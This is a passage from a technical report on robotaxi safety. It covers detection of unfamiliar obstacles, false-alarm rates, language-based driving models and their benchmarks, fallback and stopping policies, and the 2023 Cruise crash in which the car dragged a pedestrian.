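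| Method | Unknown objects missed, voxels | Unknown objects missed, pillars | AP for unknown objects, voxels | AP for unknown objects, pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 44.6% | 46.0% | 13.7% | 19.3% |
| Energy | 73.8% | 89.2% | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Training on rescaled objects | 37.0% | 66.7% | 24.7% | 10.2% |
| ALOOD | 37.3% | 38.8% | 21.5% | 24.7% |

Energy did much worse than plain softmax, although it has a stronger theoretical basis. One possible reason is that CenterPoint learns to score each category separately, so the sum of its logits may be a poor measure of how familiar an object is. The third method creates outliers by stretching or shrinking known objects. It narrowly beat ALOOD on two of these measures with voxels but did badly with pillars, while ALOOD worked about equally well with both.

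Whether the improvement comes from language is less clear. Without the box dimensions, the mixed-in scene information and an extra layer that adapts the features, ALOOD missed 46.2% of unknown objects on the voxel version, slightly more than softmax did. Adding the box dimensions accounts for most of the improvement. Objects of unusual size are often unknown, and a method could probably use that fact without any sentences.

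Even the best result leaves more than a third of the unknown objects undetected while flagging 5% of the known ones as unknown. The method also works only on objects that CenterPoint has put a box around, so if the detector ignores a deer completely, ALOOD cannot score it.

### Labelling every pixel

Segmentation assigns a category to every pixel in a camera image, so it doesn't need a box around each object. *Leveraging Text-Driven Semantic Variation for Robust OOD Segmentation* (Song and Lee, 2025) combines CLIP with a segmentation network and gives the combined model descriptions of both known and unknown things. Song and Lee sample 10,000 words from WordNet, a dictionary database, and discard those too close in meaning to the known categories. They sort the rest into 50 groups by how far their meanings are from those categories, and the network learns a prompt for each group. For instance,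 "cart" might fall in a nearer group than "trombone".

The network also trains on outliers. Song and Lee paste objects from a general photo collection into street scenes. About half the time, they also add random noise to the network's features for those objects, which gives the network more varied examples than the pasted pictures alone.

FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that the software flags as unknown when it catches 95% of the unknown ones. The method averages an AP of 87.9% and an FPR95 of 5.4% across five test sets. The next best method in the comparison, RPL+CoroCL, averages 84.0% and 5.7%, and needs about four times as much computation.

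| Test set | AP, Song and Lee | FPR95, Song and Lee | AP, RPL+CoroCL | FPR95, RPL+CoroCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 99.0% | 1.1% | 92.5% | 0.9% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 69.7% | 15.0% | 70.6% | 2.5% |
| SMIYC Anomaly | 93.9% | 1.1% | 88.6% | 7.2% |
| SMIYC Obstacle | 95.3% | 1.8% | 96.9% | 0.1% |
| Road Anomaly | 81.6% | 8.0% | 71.6% | 17.7% |

The method has a weakness that matters for driving but does not show in its average. On Lost & Found, which contains small hazards in real road scenes, it wrongly flags 15% of ordinary pixels, or about 300,000 in a two-megapixel image. That is six times as many as its rival. It also does worse than its rival on the Obstacle set. Its highest AP is on Static, whose synthetic scenes may suit a network trained on pasted objects.

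### Asking only whether space is filled

A car usually doesn't need to know what an obstacle is to avoid hitting it. Class-free detection identifies which parts of the space around the car contain something solid, without categorising the object.

A car with lidar can detect unfamiliar objects largely from their geometry. The software fits a surface to the points that come from the road and removes those points. It then groups the remaining points that lie above the surface and close together, and treats each cluster as an object, whether or not any training example resembled it. A sofa on a motorway produces a cluster about as readily as a car does.

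An occupancy grid combines such measurements over time. The software divides the surroundings into cells, perhaps 20 centimetres wide, and stores for each one the probability p that something fills it. An echo from inside a cell raises the probability, and a laser pulse that passes through lowers it. The sums are easiest with the log-odds l = log(p/(1 − p)), because every new measurement m simply adds a term:

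l_new = l_old + log(p(filled | m) / (1 − p(filled | m)))

This form assumes that each cell starts with a 50% chance of being filled. If one echo would raise that to 70%, three independent echoes raise it to about 93%. A cell hidden behind a lorry gets no measurements and stays at 50%, so the planner can treat it as unknown instead of empty. Some newer systems use a trained neural network to estimate the grid from camera images. They depend on training data again, but the network only has to learn whether a cell is filled or empty.

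Lidar can still miss a thin object. If its scan lines are 0.4 degrees apart, they are about 21 centimetres apart at 30 metres, and a chain two centimetres thick could hang between two of them. A sagging chain would cross some of the lines but might produce only a few scattered points, which the software could discard as noise. This could explain some of the collisions in the 2025 recall, although the recall report doesn't give this much detail.

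The software also has to distinguish harmless solid objects from dangerous ones, or the car would brake for every plastic bag. Waymo's system does this by giving objects a damage score. In May 2024 a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes the conditions for such a collision: the perception software gave a pole a low damage score, and the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the driving surface. The pole was in the car's path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car keep clear. By this account, the software detected the pole but gave it too low a damage score for the car to avoid it.

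A filled cell also doesn't show where its contents are going. Uber's label "other" worked much like an occupancy grid without motion, because the software detected that something occupied a spot and treated it as stationary. That spot was not in the car's way until the woman reached its lane. Class-free detection therefore also has to measure speed, by following a cluster of points from one frame to the next. Somebody walking at 1.4 metres per second moves 70 centimetres in half a second, which lidar can measure at short range without a label.

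### Why good detectors raise so many false alarms

Suppose an OOD detector checks 10 camera frames a second. It raises an alarm on 95% of frames that contain a novel obstacle and on 5% of those that don't. These would be good results on the benchmarks above. Now suppose one frame in a million contains a novel obstacle.

The detector checks 36,000 frames an hour, nearly all of them ordinary. It raises a false alarm on 5% of the ordinary frames, which is about 1,800 an hour, or one every two seconds. Over a million frames, or about 28 hours of driving, it raises about 50,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 true ones, so only about one alarm in 53,000 is real. If one frame in a hundred contained a novel obstacle, as might be the case in a test set, about one alarm in six from the same detector would be real.

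False alarms are more common per frame than per object, because a frame may contain many objects. At ALOOD's threshold, the software wrongly flags 5% of known objects as unknown. With 20 known objects in view and independent errors, 64% of frames would contain at least one false alarm.

According to the NTSB, Uber introduced its one-second suppression of braking because it was concerned that false alarms would set off extreme manoeuvres. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) records an investigation into cars from Zoox, a robotaxi company, whose unexpected sudden braking led other vehicles to run into them from behind. Sudden braking can lead to such collisions whatever triggers it, so a detector with 1,800 false alarms an hour could not be allowed to control the brakes directly.

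### Tracking over time and combining sensors

An alarm from this detector is 19 times as likely when a novel obstacle is present as when none is (95% divided by 5%). By Bayes' rule, each independent alarm therefore multiplies the odds by 19. If the odds start at one to a million, then after n alarms they are

odds = 19^n / 1,000,000

One alarm leaves them at about 1 in 53,000. Four bring the probability to roughly 12%, and the fifth raises it to 71%.

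A tracker can combine these alarms by following one object through several frames. If the software reacts only to five alarms in a row, false alarms fall from 1,800 an hour to about one in 90 hours. But it then catches only 77% of novel obstacles in the first five frames, because it misses any that don't trigger an alarm in every frame. Requiring four alarms out of five catches 98%, with about one false alarm an hour. Either rule takes half a second, during which a car at 40 km/h travels more than five metres.

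These figures hold only if errors in successive frames are independent, and they usually aren't. If a patch of steam looks like an obstacle now, it will probably look like one a tenth of a second later. Suppose each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 1,800 alarms an hour then come from about 180 separate objects or patches, of which 118 cause false alarms for at least five frames in a row. Tracking would remove the brief false alarms, but the car would still get nearly two persistent ones a minute.

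Sensor fusion, or combining data from different kinds of sensor, helps because those sensors tend to make different mistakes. A life-size picture of a cyclist on the back of a van may fool a camera, but lidar measures a flat surface. Steam that scatters laser light has little effect on radar. If two sensors with independent errors both raise an alarm in each of three frames, the odds are 47 to 1 that the obstacle is real. But requiring all six alarms also makes the system miss more real obstacles. Lidar can't confirm a thin chain that the camera sees if the chain falls between its scan lines, so a sensible system weights each sensor by how well it can detect that kind of object at that distance.

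The Tempe crash showed that the benefit of multiple sensors depends on how the software combines their data. Radar detected the woman first and estimated her speed. When lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software discarded the radar information and treated her as a new object with no history and no measurable velocity.

The Volvo also had a separately designed, factory-installed automatic emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

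After the crash, Uber enabled the Volvo system alongside its own and removed the one-second suppression. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result doesn't show how the change would work on faster roads.

A car that reliably detects something unfamiliar must still choose how to respond. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers the May 2026 flooding recall, describes Waymo cars on faster roads that could detect a flooded lane as potentially impassable and slow down, but not stop.

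## Can a model that reasons about a scene work out what to do?

A car that detects a flooded lane still needs planning software that makes it stop. If neither the software's rules nor its driving data cover the scene, general knowledge might help, so many developers build on models also trained on a wide range of text and images. A fleet may have recorded very few fallen trees, or people directing traffic around them, but both appear in many photographs and news reports.

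The result is usually a vision-language-action model, which often outputs a written explanation along with the driving path. Researchers say such a model "reasons" when it generates text about the scene before generating the path, whether or not the text is correct or improves the driving.

### From camera images to a path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) explains how one such model works. NVIDIA built it, and Liu and colleagues later used it to test their generated side views.

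The model first converts each camera image into tokens, lists of numbers that a language model can process as it does words. It divides an image of 448 by 280 pixels into 640 patches, computes features for each patch, and shrinks the resulting grid to 160 tokens. Seven cameras produce 1,120 tokens per moment, and the model takes in several moments at once. NVIDIA also describes a compact version that merges the images from all the cameras into one three-dimensional representation, which needs only 288 tokens however many cameras the car has.

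The tokens go into Cosmos-Reason, a model that NVIDIA had already trained on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video, including about 24,700 on driving videos. It generates the reasoning text first, then the path. Each new token depends on everything before it, so the path can depend on the text as well as on the images and the car's recent motion.

The path consists of 64 steps of a tenth of a second each, or about six seconds of driving. For each step, the model outputs an acceleration a and a curvature κ, which measures how sharply the car turns. Software then updates the speed v and the heading θ:

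v_next = v + a·Δt

θ_next = θ + κ·v·Δt + ½·κ·a·Δt²

At a steady 5 metres per second, a curvature of 0.1 per metre (a circle with a radius of 10 metres) turns the car by about 3 degrees in one step. NVIDIA chose this form because training on raw positions was sensitive to sensor noise. The equations also rule out some impossible paths, such as one in which the car slides sideways.

Generating these numbers one by one as text would be slow, so a separate decoder produces the whole path at once. It starts from random numbers and shifts them in steps towards a path that fits the model's other tokens, a method called flow matching. Different random starts can lead to different sensible paths, such as braking behind a slow lorry or overtaking it.

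Recordings show what a driver did but not why, so NVIDIA added explanations to its training data. For each clip, a person or an automated system marks the moment of decision and chooses at most one decision about speed and one about steering from a fixed list, which includes yielding and changing lanes. The label also gives the causes visible up to that moment, but nothing that happened later. After training on these labels, the model is trained further with reinforcement learning, in which a large reasoning model scores its explanations and a further reward favours paths that match them.

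NVIDIA reports that its reasoning model had up to 12% better planning accuracy on difficult cases than a version that outputs only a path. It also reports that, in simulation, the car left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. NVIDIA made these measurements itself, against its own baseline.

### A fallen tree and a worker

Suppose a tree has fallen across both lanes of a narrow street, and a worker in an orange jacket is waving cars onto the pavement where the kerb is low. A robotaxi arrives at 40 km/h, and its driving data contains no example that combines a fallen tree, a worker and a detour over a pavement.

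General knowledge could supply much of what the driving data lack. A tree trunk is solid, unlike an inflatable paddling pool. People in bright jackets beside an obstruction often direct traffic, and a beckoning arm means "come this way". Cars don't belong on pavements, but a driver may use one when somebody in charge of the scene says so. The model might generate a sentence such as "Tree blocks both lanes; worker is directing vehicles onto the left pavement; slow to walking pace and mount the kerb if clear". The decoder would then produce a path for the car to brake, steer left over the kerb and return to the road past the tree.

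Any part of that sentence could be wrong. The worker may be waving to a cyclist behind the car, or the branches may hide a pedestrian on the pavement. The wording would be just as confident whether it was right or wrong. The car also has to use its sensors to measure the gap between the trunk and the garden wall, because general knowledge can't establish whether it is 2.4 metres or 1.9.

The steering decisions in NVIDIA's training labels come from a list that includes briefly crossing a lane line to get round a blockage and pulling over to the kerb, but not driving along a pavement. The list of possible causes is open-ended, so a label could mention the worker. To drive along the pavement, the model would have to combine the labelled decisions and causes into a manoeuvre that no label describes.

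Motional, a US robotaxi developer, and researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, released a dataset meant to provide more examples of this kind of reasoning. *nuReasoning* (2026) describes the dataset, which has 20,000 clips, each about 20 seconds long, with explanations that people have checked. For the fallen tree, a spatial explanation would describe where the trunk lies and which side is open. A decision explanation would give the right action and the reason for it, and a counterfactual explanation would describe what might happen if the car ignored the worker.

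Motional's Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, argues that a driving model has to reason through situations it has never encountered. He says the nuReasoning dataset contains 247,000 explanations and 105 hours of driving, selected from 10,000 hours of recordings, and is five times larger than its predecessors. But the dataset is not itself a driving system, and its clips show only events that Motional's cars recorded. It will help with a new event only if models can transfer what they learn from the recorded ones.

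### One model, two models, or a model with rules

Alpamayo uses one end-to-end model to produce both the text and the path. The main practical objection is computing delay. The survey *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, August 2026) puts the time available for each update of a car's controls at 20 to 100 milliseconds, and a single run of a vision-language model on typical in-car hardware at 500 to 2,000 milliseconds. At 40 km/h, a car travels about 1 metre in 100 milliseconds and 22 metres in two seconds.

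NVIDIA replies that Alpamayo needed only 99 milliseconds in its road tests, which is just within the limit. Other developers use language in training and remove it from the finished car. Guo and Su cite Orion-Lite, a small network trained to copy a language-based driving model about 70 times its size. It outperformed the larger model on a simulated test, but it generates no text for engineers to inspect.

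A second design pairs a fast driving model with a slower reasoning model. In *HERMES* (Tang, You and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model in the cloud receives images from eight cameras and the car's recent motion. It writes a description of the scene, a risk level, an intended manoeuvre, a short plan and a reason for the plan. Another network converts these notes into two lists of numbers, which a lighter driving model uses along with its own camera data. The driving model gives the planning notes a weight of 0.3, so that a bad note is less likely to override what it has learned from the images.

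Tang and colleagues report that HERMES planned better paths than recent rivals on recordings of rare events. However, they prepared the notes in advance, and people checked them all. The experiment therefore tests how much accurate notes help, but not whether a cloud model could write them in time. In the tree scene, a note about the worker's arm might be out of date after a few seconds, though one about the trunk would still be useful. The intended manoeuvre is also limited to "go straight", "turn left", "turn right" or "stop", so only the free-text plan could mention the pavement.

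Some systems run the slow model only when they need it. Guo and Su describe DualDriveVLA, which calls its language model in about 15% of scenarios and runs 1.9 times as fast as a system that always uses one. But these systems have to recognise which scenarios are unusual, so they face the same problems of missed objects and false alarms as novelty detection. Guo and Su found that such systems don't check their choices against any measure of how unfamiliar a scene is. The systems' developers also don't examine what happens when a system wrongly treats a dangerous scene as easy.

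In a third design, written rules check the path that a learned planner proposes. Suppose the path takes the car along the pavement at 5 metres per second, and the branches hide everything beyond 8 metres. With half a second to react and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs

5 × 0.5 + 5² / (2 × 4) ≈ 5.6 metres

to stop, so the path passes. At 7 metres per second it would need about 9.6 metres, and the checker would reject the path. Engineers can read such a rule and test it separately from the network. Kannan argues that some end-to-end systems lack the "intermediate guardrails" that a car needs before the human driver can leave.

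A checker still depends on perception, so it can't keep the car away from a pedestrian the software has missed. Its rules can also be too strict. A rule against driving on the pavement would reject the right path round the tree. Engineers could add an exception for when a worker waves the car on, but the checker would then rely on the network to interpret the gesture, and misread gestures are among the errors it was supposed to catch.

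### Recognising ordinary things in odd places

A model can't reason correctly about a pedestrian it hasn't noticed. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten vision-language models could recognise everyday things in unusual circumstances. Its images come from driving datasets and general photo collections. An object counts as unusual if it has little to do with the main subject of the image or has an abnormal form. To find such cases, Lin and colleagues used CLIP and another model, BLIP-2, to score how well each object's name matched the image. The hard cases are those that both models flagged.

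The test asks whether the image contains a given object, and then asks the opposite question, so guessing gives 50%. Most models scored 20 to 30 percentage points lower on the hard cases than on ordinary ones. GPT-4o, for example, fell from 92% to 65%. Lin and colleagues also tried asking the models to work step by step:

| Model | Ordinary cases | Hard cases | Ordinary cases, step by step | Hard cases, step by step |
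|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 91.1% | 63.5% | 94.4% | 73.5% |
| InternVL2 | 90.9% | 59.1% | 93.2% | 69.3% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 84.8% | 63.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 92.7% | 66.3% | 74.5% | 61.1% |

Answering step by step raised Gemini's and InternVL2's accuracy on hard cases by about ten points, but lowered Llama's accuracy on both hard and ordinary cases. It also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary cases, from 92% to 78%. Extra text can therefore introduce errors into a task the model would otherwise have done well.

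The test involves no driving, and the models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. Lin and colleagues also selected the hard cases because two related models had difficulty with them. The drop therefore shows that these models can fail on everyday objects in some images, but not how often that would happen on a road.

### Driving through unfamiliar scenes

Developers keep language models in cars mainly to handle rare events, but Guo and Su found in their survey that researchers rarely test the models on data that differ from the training data. Good results on an ordinary test can be misleading. The survey cites a finding that keeping to the lane and checking for collisions is largely enough to solve nuPlan, a widely used planning test.

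*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures how much worse a model drives when a scene changes. It uses 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a closed-loop driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a familiar situation and the other an unfamiliar version of it, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Some changes, such as a cone in the next lane, should not affect how the model drives. Others call for behaviour that is rare in the training data, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road.

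Across seven learned driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. SimLingo is a vision-language-action model that uses one front camera, and its success rate fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a relative drop of 30.6%.

| Model | Information it receives | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orion (uses language) | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
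| SimLingo (uses language) | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | True positions of objects | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based driver | True positions of objects | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

Using language gave the models no consistent advantage. Orion's success rate dropped only slightly, but it was low to begin with, and SimLingo's drop was nearly the largest.

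The fully blocked road scenario resembles the fallen tree example, but without the worker. Trucks, vans or hay bales cover the whole width of the road, and the car should stop and wait. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle in the way and still planned to drive at full speed. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of everything from the simulator, did worst of the four strongest models. Its score, which combines success with driving quality, fell by 69.5%. The failure was in planning, so better sensors would not have helped.

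In another scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a life-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models went from near-perfect scores to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture. TransFuser++ crashed too, even though it has lidar.

Gerstenecker and colleagues extended the rule-based driver's rules to cover the new scenarios and gave it the true position of every object. Its result confirms that the routes are drivable and that rules work for situations their writers know about, but it doesn't test how the rules would handle situations their writers didn't anticipate.

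None of the seven learned models is a robotaxi company's production system, and Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that the scores carry over directly to real roads. Motional has responded to the shortage of tests with a public challenge based on nuReasoning, whose winners are due to be named in December 2026.

### When generated text helps the driving

In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues at Bosch Research (2026) measured how SimLingo's text affects its driving. They ran the model repeatedly on 220 simulated routes, with and without the text. The text clearly improved the driving on 14.5% of the routes, made it worse on 23.6%, and made no clear difference on the other 61.8%.

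They then trained a very small network to switch the text on only when it was likely to help. To train it, they ran SimLingo with and without text on about 400 other routes and marked those where text raised the success rate by more than ten percentage points. The switch uses SimLingo's internal numbers at the point where the model would begin either the text or the path. With the switch, SimLingo generated text on 21% of frames, and its success rate rose from 67.3% to 76.2%. Never generating text gave 69.6%, so most of the gain came from choosing when to generate it.

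Ling and colleagues also ran this version on Fail2Drive. Success rose from 55.0% to 59.0% on the unfamiliar routes and from 79.3% to 84.0% on the familiar ones, so the gap between them barely changed. BevAD, a camera-based model trained without language labels, reached 68.7% on the unfamiliar routes.

Turning the text on in complex scenes gave a success rate of at most 71.4%, and a switch trained for a different driving model gave SimLingo 71.6%. The switch trained for SimLingo therefore seems to turn the text on when SimLingo's own text is reliable, which is not necessarily when a person would stop to think.

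Computing delay remains a problem. The average time per frame fell from 1.40 to 0.55 seconds, but at 40 km/h the car would still travel 6 metres in that time. Frames with text, which are the ones where the text is supposed to matter, take about as long as before. The simulator appears to wait for the model, since one second of simulated driving took SimLingo about 28 seconds. If so, these success rates include no penalty for reacting late.

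### Whether the explanation matches the path

An engineer can't tell from a sensible explanation alone whether it led to the path. The design lets the text influence the path, but the path also depends directly on the images, and a network can learn to produce a good path while making little use of the text. Ling and colleagues' finding that text made no clear difference on most routes is consistent with this.

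A model can learn from its training data to give poor explanations. *Alpamayo-R1* shows examples from earlier public datasets. In one label, the reason given for keeping a steady speed is that there are cones and a digger ahead, which would be a better reason to slow down. In the same label, an instruction to turn left is dismissed as probably meant for later. Other labels contain advice to be cautious but no specific action.

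NVIDIA addresses the vague labels with a fixed list of decisions, and the mismatch between text and path with reinforcement learning. The company reports that this training raised agreement between the two by 37%, and the quality of the text, as scored by another AI model, by 45%. But an explanation and a path can agree and both be wrong. If the model misreads a wave meant for the cyclist, it can generate a clear explanation for mounting the kerb and then a path that mounts it.

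Guo and Su attribute such errors to training, which rewards text that fits the patterns of language even if it doesn't match what the cameras recorded. Some developers compare the text with measured positions or filter it before it can affect the controls, but the survey found no common measure of how well these remedies work.

*Alpamayo-R1* argues that readable text at least makes it possible to check a decision while the car is moving. Software could compare the text with the path and the sensor data, and reject the path if they don't match. The car would then need another path, and if a tree is lying across both lanes, that may mean braking to a stop.

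## Is stopping a safe response when the car is unsure?

A car that brakes for a tree across both lanes avoids hitting it but is then stopped in traffic. Whether it should stay there depends on where the car is and whether the software has enough information about the surroundings to move safely.

### How the software chooses a fallback

An ADS may abandon its normal trip for several reasons. When a scene is unfamiliar, the car is still mechanically sound, so it can slow down to gain time, or stop and ask a remote person for advice. A failed sensor or computer limits what the car can do. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) also lists a flooded road and a broken axle. After a collision, someone may be lying injured beside or under the car.

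The robotaxi company Cruise, which General Motors (GM) mostly owned, had rules that sorted malfunctions into five "degraded states" based on how well the car could still drive. The rules appear in the report of an outside investigation that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator.

| State | What has gone wrong | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless fault | Carries on until the end of the shift |
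| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finishes the trip under stricter limits, then returns to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts the driving task at risk | Pulls over at the roadside and parks |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system and steers clear of high-risk areas such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

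The worse the fault, the less control the car has over where it stops. A car in state 5 may stop in the middle of a junction.

A stop in the lane can have two causes that look the same to the driver behind. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* distinguishes a working automated driving system (ADS) that stops in its path, and so reaches a minimal risk condition, from an ADS that has lost even its backup power. The second can't reach that condition, so a separate "failure mitigation strategy" stops the vehicle.

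Cruise had separate rules for collisions. The car either pulled over or stayed still, depending on what it had hit, where on the car the impact was and how severe the impact seemed.

### What seven operators told the Senate

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff and what their vehicles do if the connection fails. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that if a truck's request for help went unanswered, the truck would make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The other companies varied in how much they committed to in their replies.

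| Operator | Fallback described in its letter |
|---|---|
| Aurora | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answers |
| Motional | Stops and asks when unsure; if the link fails, moves to a safe position or stays in one |
| Nuro | Comes to a "safe state" after total loss of connection |
| Waymo | Looks for a place to pull over if the link fails; also pulls over after a collision |
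| Zoox | Can reach a minimal risk condition, such as a pullover, without a connection |
| Tesla | None for a lost link; staff can move a stuck car at up to 10 mph |
| May Mobility | None |

Nuro does not define "safe state," so the term could mean anything from a parking bay to a traffic lane. Markey also asked for the companies' internal policies, including their fallback planning, but none of the letters includes them. The letters therefore show what the companies want their vehicles to do, but not how the software ranks possible stopping places or how often it fails to reach a good one.

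Two of the companies have prepared for a car that stops in a bad place. Tesla says its low-speed remote control lets staff move a vehicle from a "compromising position" without waiting for somebody to arrive. Waymo's letter describes a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph from a lane on a fast road onto the shoulder. Waymo says it has never used this tool outside training.

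### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

At 9:29 that evening, a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. When the light turned green, both drove across the intersection. On the far side, a woman was using the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She had crossed the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking, and its driver later fled.

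Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, reconstructed what the Cruise software did. The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it checked only whether either would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other. The Nissan hit her, carried her for about 1.7 seconds, and then threw her into the Cruise car's lane. By then the software had mostly lost track of her, but it detected that something occupied the space ahead and began to brake a quarter of a second before contact. The car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel, and stopped 1.78 seconds after contact.

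Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by braking as soon as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact. It thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too, since even drivers who expect a hazard typically take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond.

The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after it stopped. The collision software used the most recent tracking data to work out where the impact had occurred. Those data came from lidar sensors, which could detect only the woman's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, because the car's own body hid the rest of her. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. Its rules required an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but a stop in the outermost lane after a side impact.

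The car was already in the outermost lane, but its stored map had the edge of that lane labelled wrongly, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to look for a better one. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on the left side had her lower legs in view the whole time. The software detected them briefly but didn't classify or track them, and it never registered that a person was underneath. The car stopped 8.8 seconds after contact because one rear wheel had turned so differently from the others that the system treated it as a malfunction and entered a degraded state. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

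The harm came from errors in the woman's estimated position and in the map, which led the fallback to move the car. Better classification would not have changed this response, because Cruise's collision rules already treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian, which is a sensible precaution.

Koopman argues that the car should not have moved without approval from Cruise's remote staff. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. He suspects that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets had encouraged the company to get them out of the way quickly. Whatever Cruise's motives, the need to clear the road conflicts with the need to check for injured people. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

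Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 copies of the driving system. Cruise updated the collision software so that the car would have stayed still in the same circumstances, though the filing doesn't explain how the new version recognises them. The company estimated that the old software could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles in total. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39% at the higher rate and 5% at the lower. The crash is therefore weak evidence that the true rate was closer to the high end of Cruise's range.

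NHTSA also had two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on pedestrians in crosswalks. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, alleging that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at their meeting the day after the crash. Cruise staff maintained that they had played the full video but admitted that they had not pointed out the dragging.

Nearly all the technical detail comes from people Cruise paid. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), who studies automated driving at the University of South Carolina, points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that ran the investigation, represented both Cruise and GM. Large parts of Exponent's analysis are also blacked out. Koopman advises readers to assume that the material shows Cruise in the best possible light. But Exponent's finding that a human would have stayed put deserves some weight because it went against its client's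 interest.

### When moving is better than staying

A car's choice after it stops can be written as a simple comparison. Let m be the expected harm from moving the car, a the expected harm per minute where it stands, b the harm per minute where it would stop next, and t the number of minutes until somebody can help. Moving is better when

m < (a − b) · t

In the Cruise crash, the car was already in the outermost lane, so pulling over would have made it almost no safer from traffic. Even a small chance that a person was underneath was therefore reason enough to stay. Waiting a few seconds for remote advice would have added little risk from traffic and might have shown that moving was extremely dangerous. Waymo's letter describes the opposite policy, in which its cars pull over after a collision whether or not a person has confirmed it. The letter does not explain how a car makes sure that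 nobody is underneath before it moves.

Stopping in a lane is much more dangerous on a motorway. According to research that Exponent cites, drivers take about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. If they then brake at 6 metres per second squared, they need 33 to 44 metres to stop from 25 mph, but roughly 130 to 160 metres from 65 mph. A car that fails to brake also hits with nearly seven times as much energy at the higher speed. A robotaxi in a motorway lane should therefore usually try to reach the shoulder if it detects a clear path there.

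Stopping on the shoulder is safer than stopping in the lane, but vehicles still pass close by, and one that drifts a little can hit the car or a passenger who has climbed out. In earlier work for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, Smith proposed a hierarchy of stopping places that runs from stopping on the spot, through an active lane, a narrow shoulder and a wide shoulder, to a car park and the entrance of a hospital emergency department. As the hospital entrance suggests, the best place may depend on the passenger's health as well as the traffic.

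Traffic at a junction is slower than on a motorway, but it comes from several directions, and one stationary car can block all of them. This is why Cruise's fourth degraded state kept some ability to steer. A car that can still drive should normally clear the junction before it stops, and it should not enter a junction if it can't see a way out on the far side.

The usual advice to stop when in doubt is dangerous on a railway crossing. A train travelling at 80 km/h and braking at half a metre per second squared needs about 490 metres to stop, and it can't steer. A car at walking pace can travel ten metres in seven seconds. Unless somebody is in its path, a car on the rails should keep moving, even if it has to crawl past something it doesn't recognise. None of the seven letters mentions railway crossings.

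A car that stops in front of a fire engine may face almost no risk itself while it delays the crew from reaching people in a burning building. A planner that counts only collisions would rate that stop as very safe. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism of the industry's safety frameworks in *When Stopping Fails*. They say these frameworks focus on avoiding collisions and on slowing or stopping when the car is uncertain, which they accept reduces the immediate risk of a crash.

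But a rule to move whenever emergency crews arrive would be dangerous too. At the Cruise crash, rescuers used the car's communication link to ask remote staff to keep the car still while they freed the woman.

### Does a car that waits in traffic count as Level 4?

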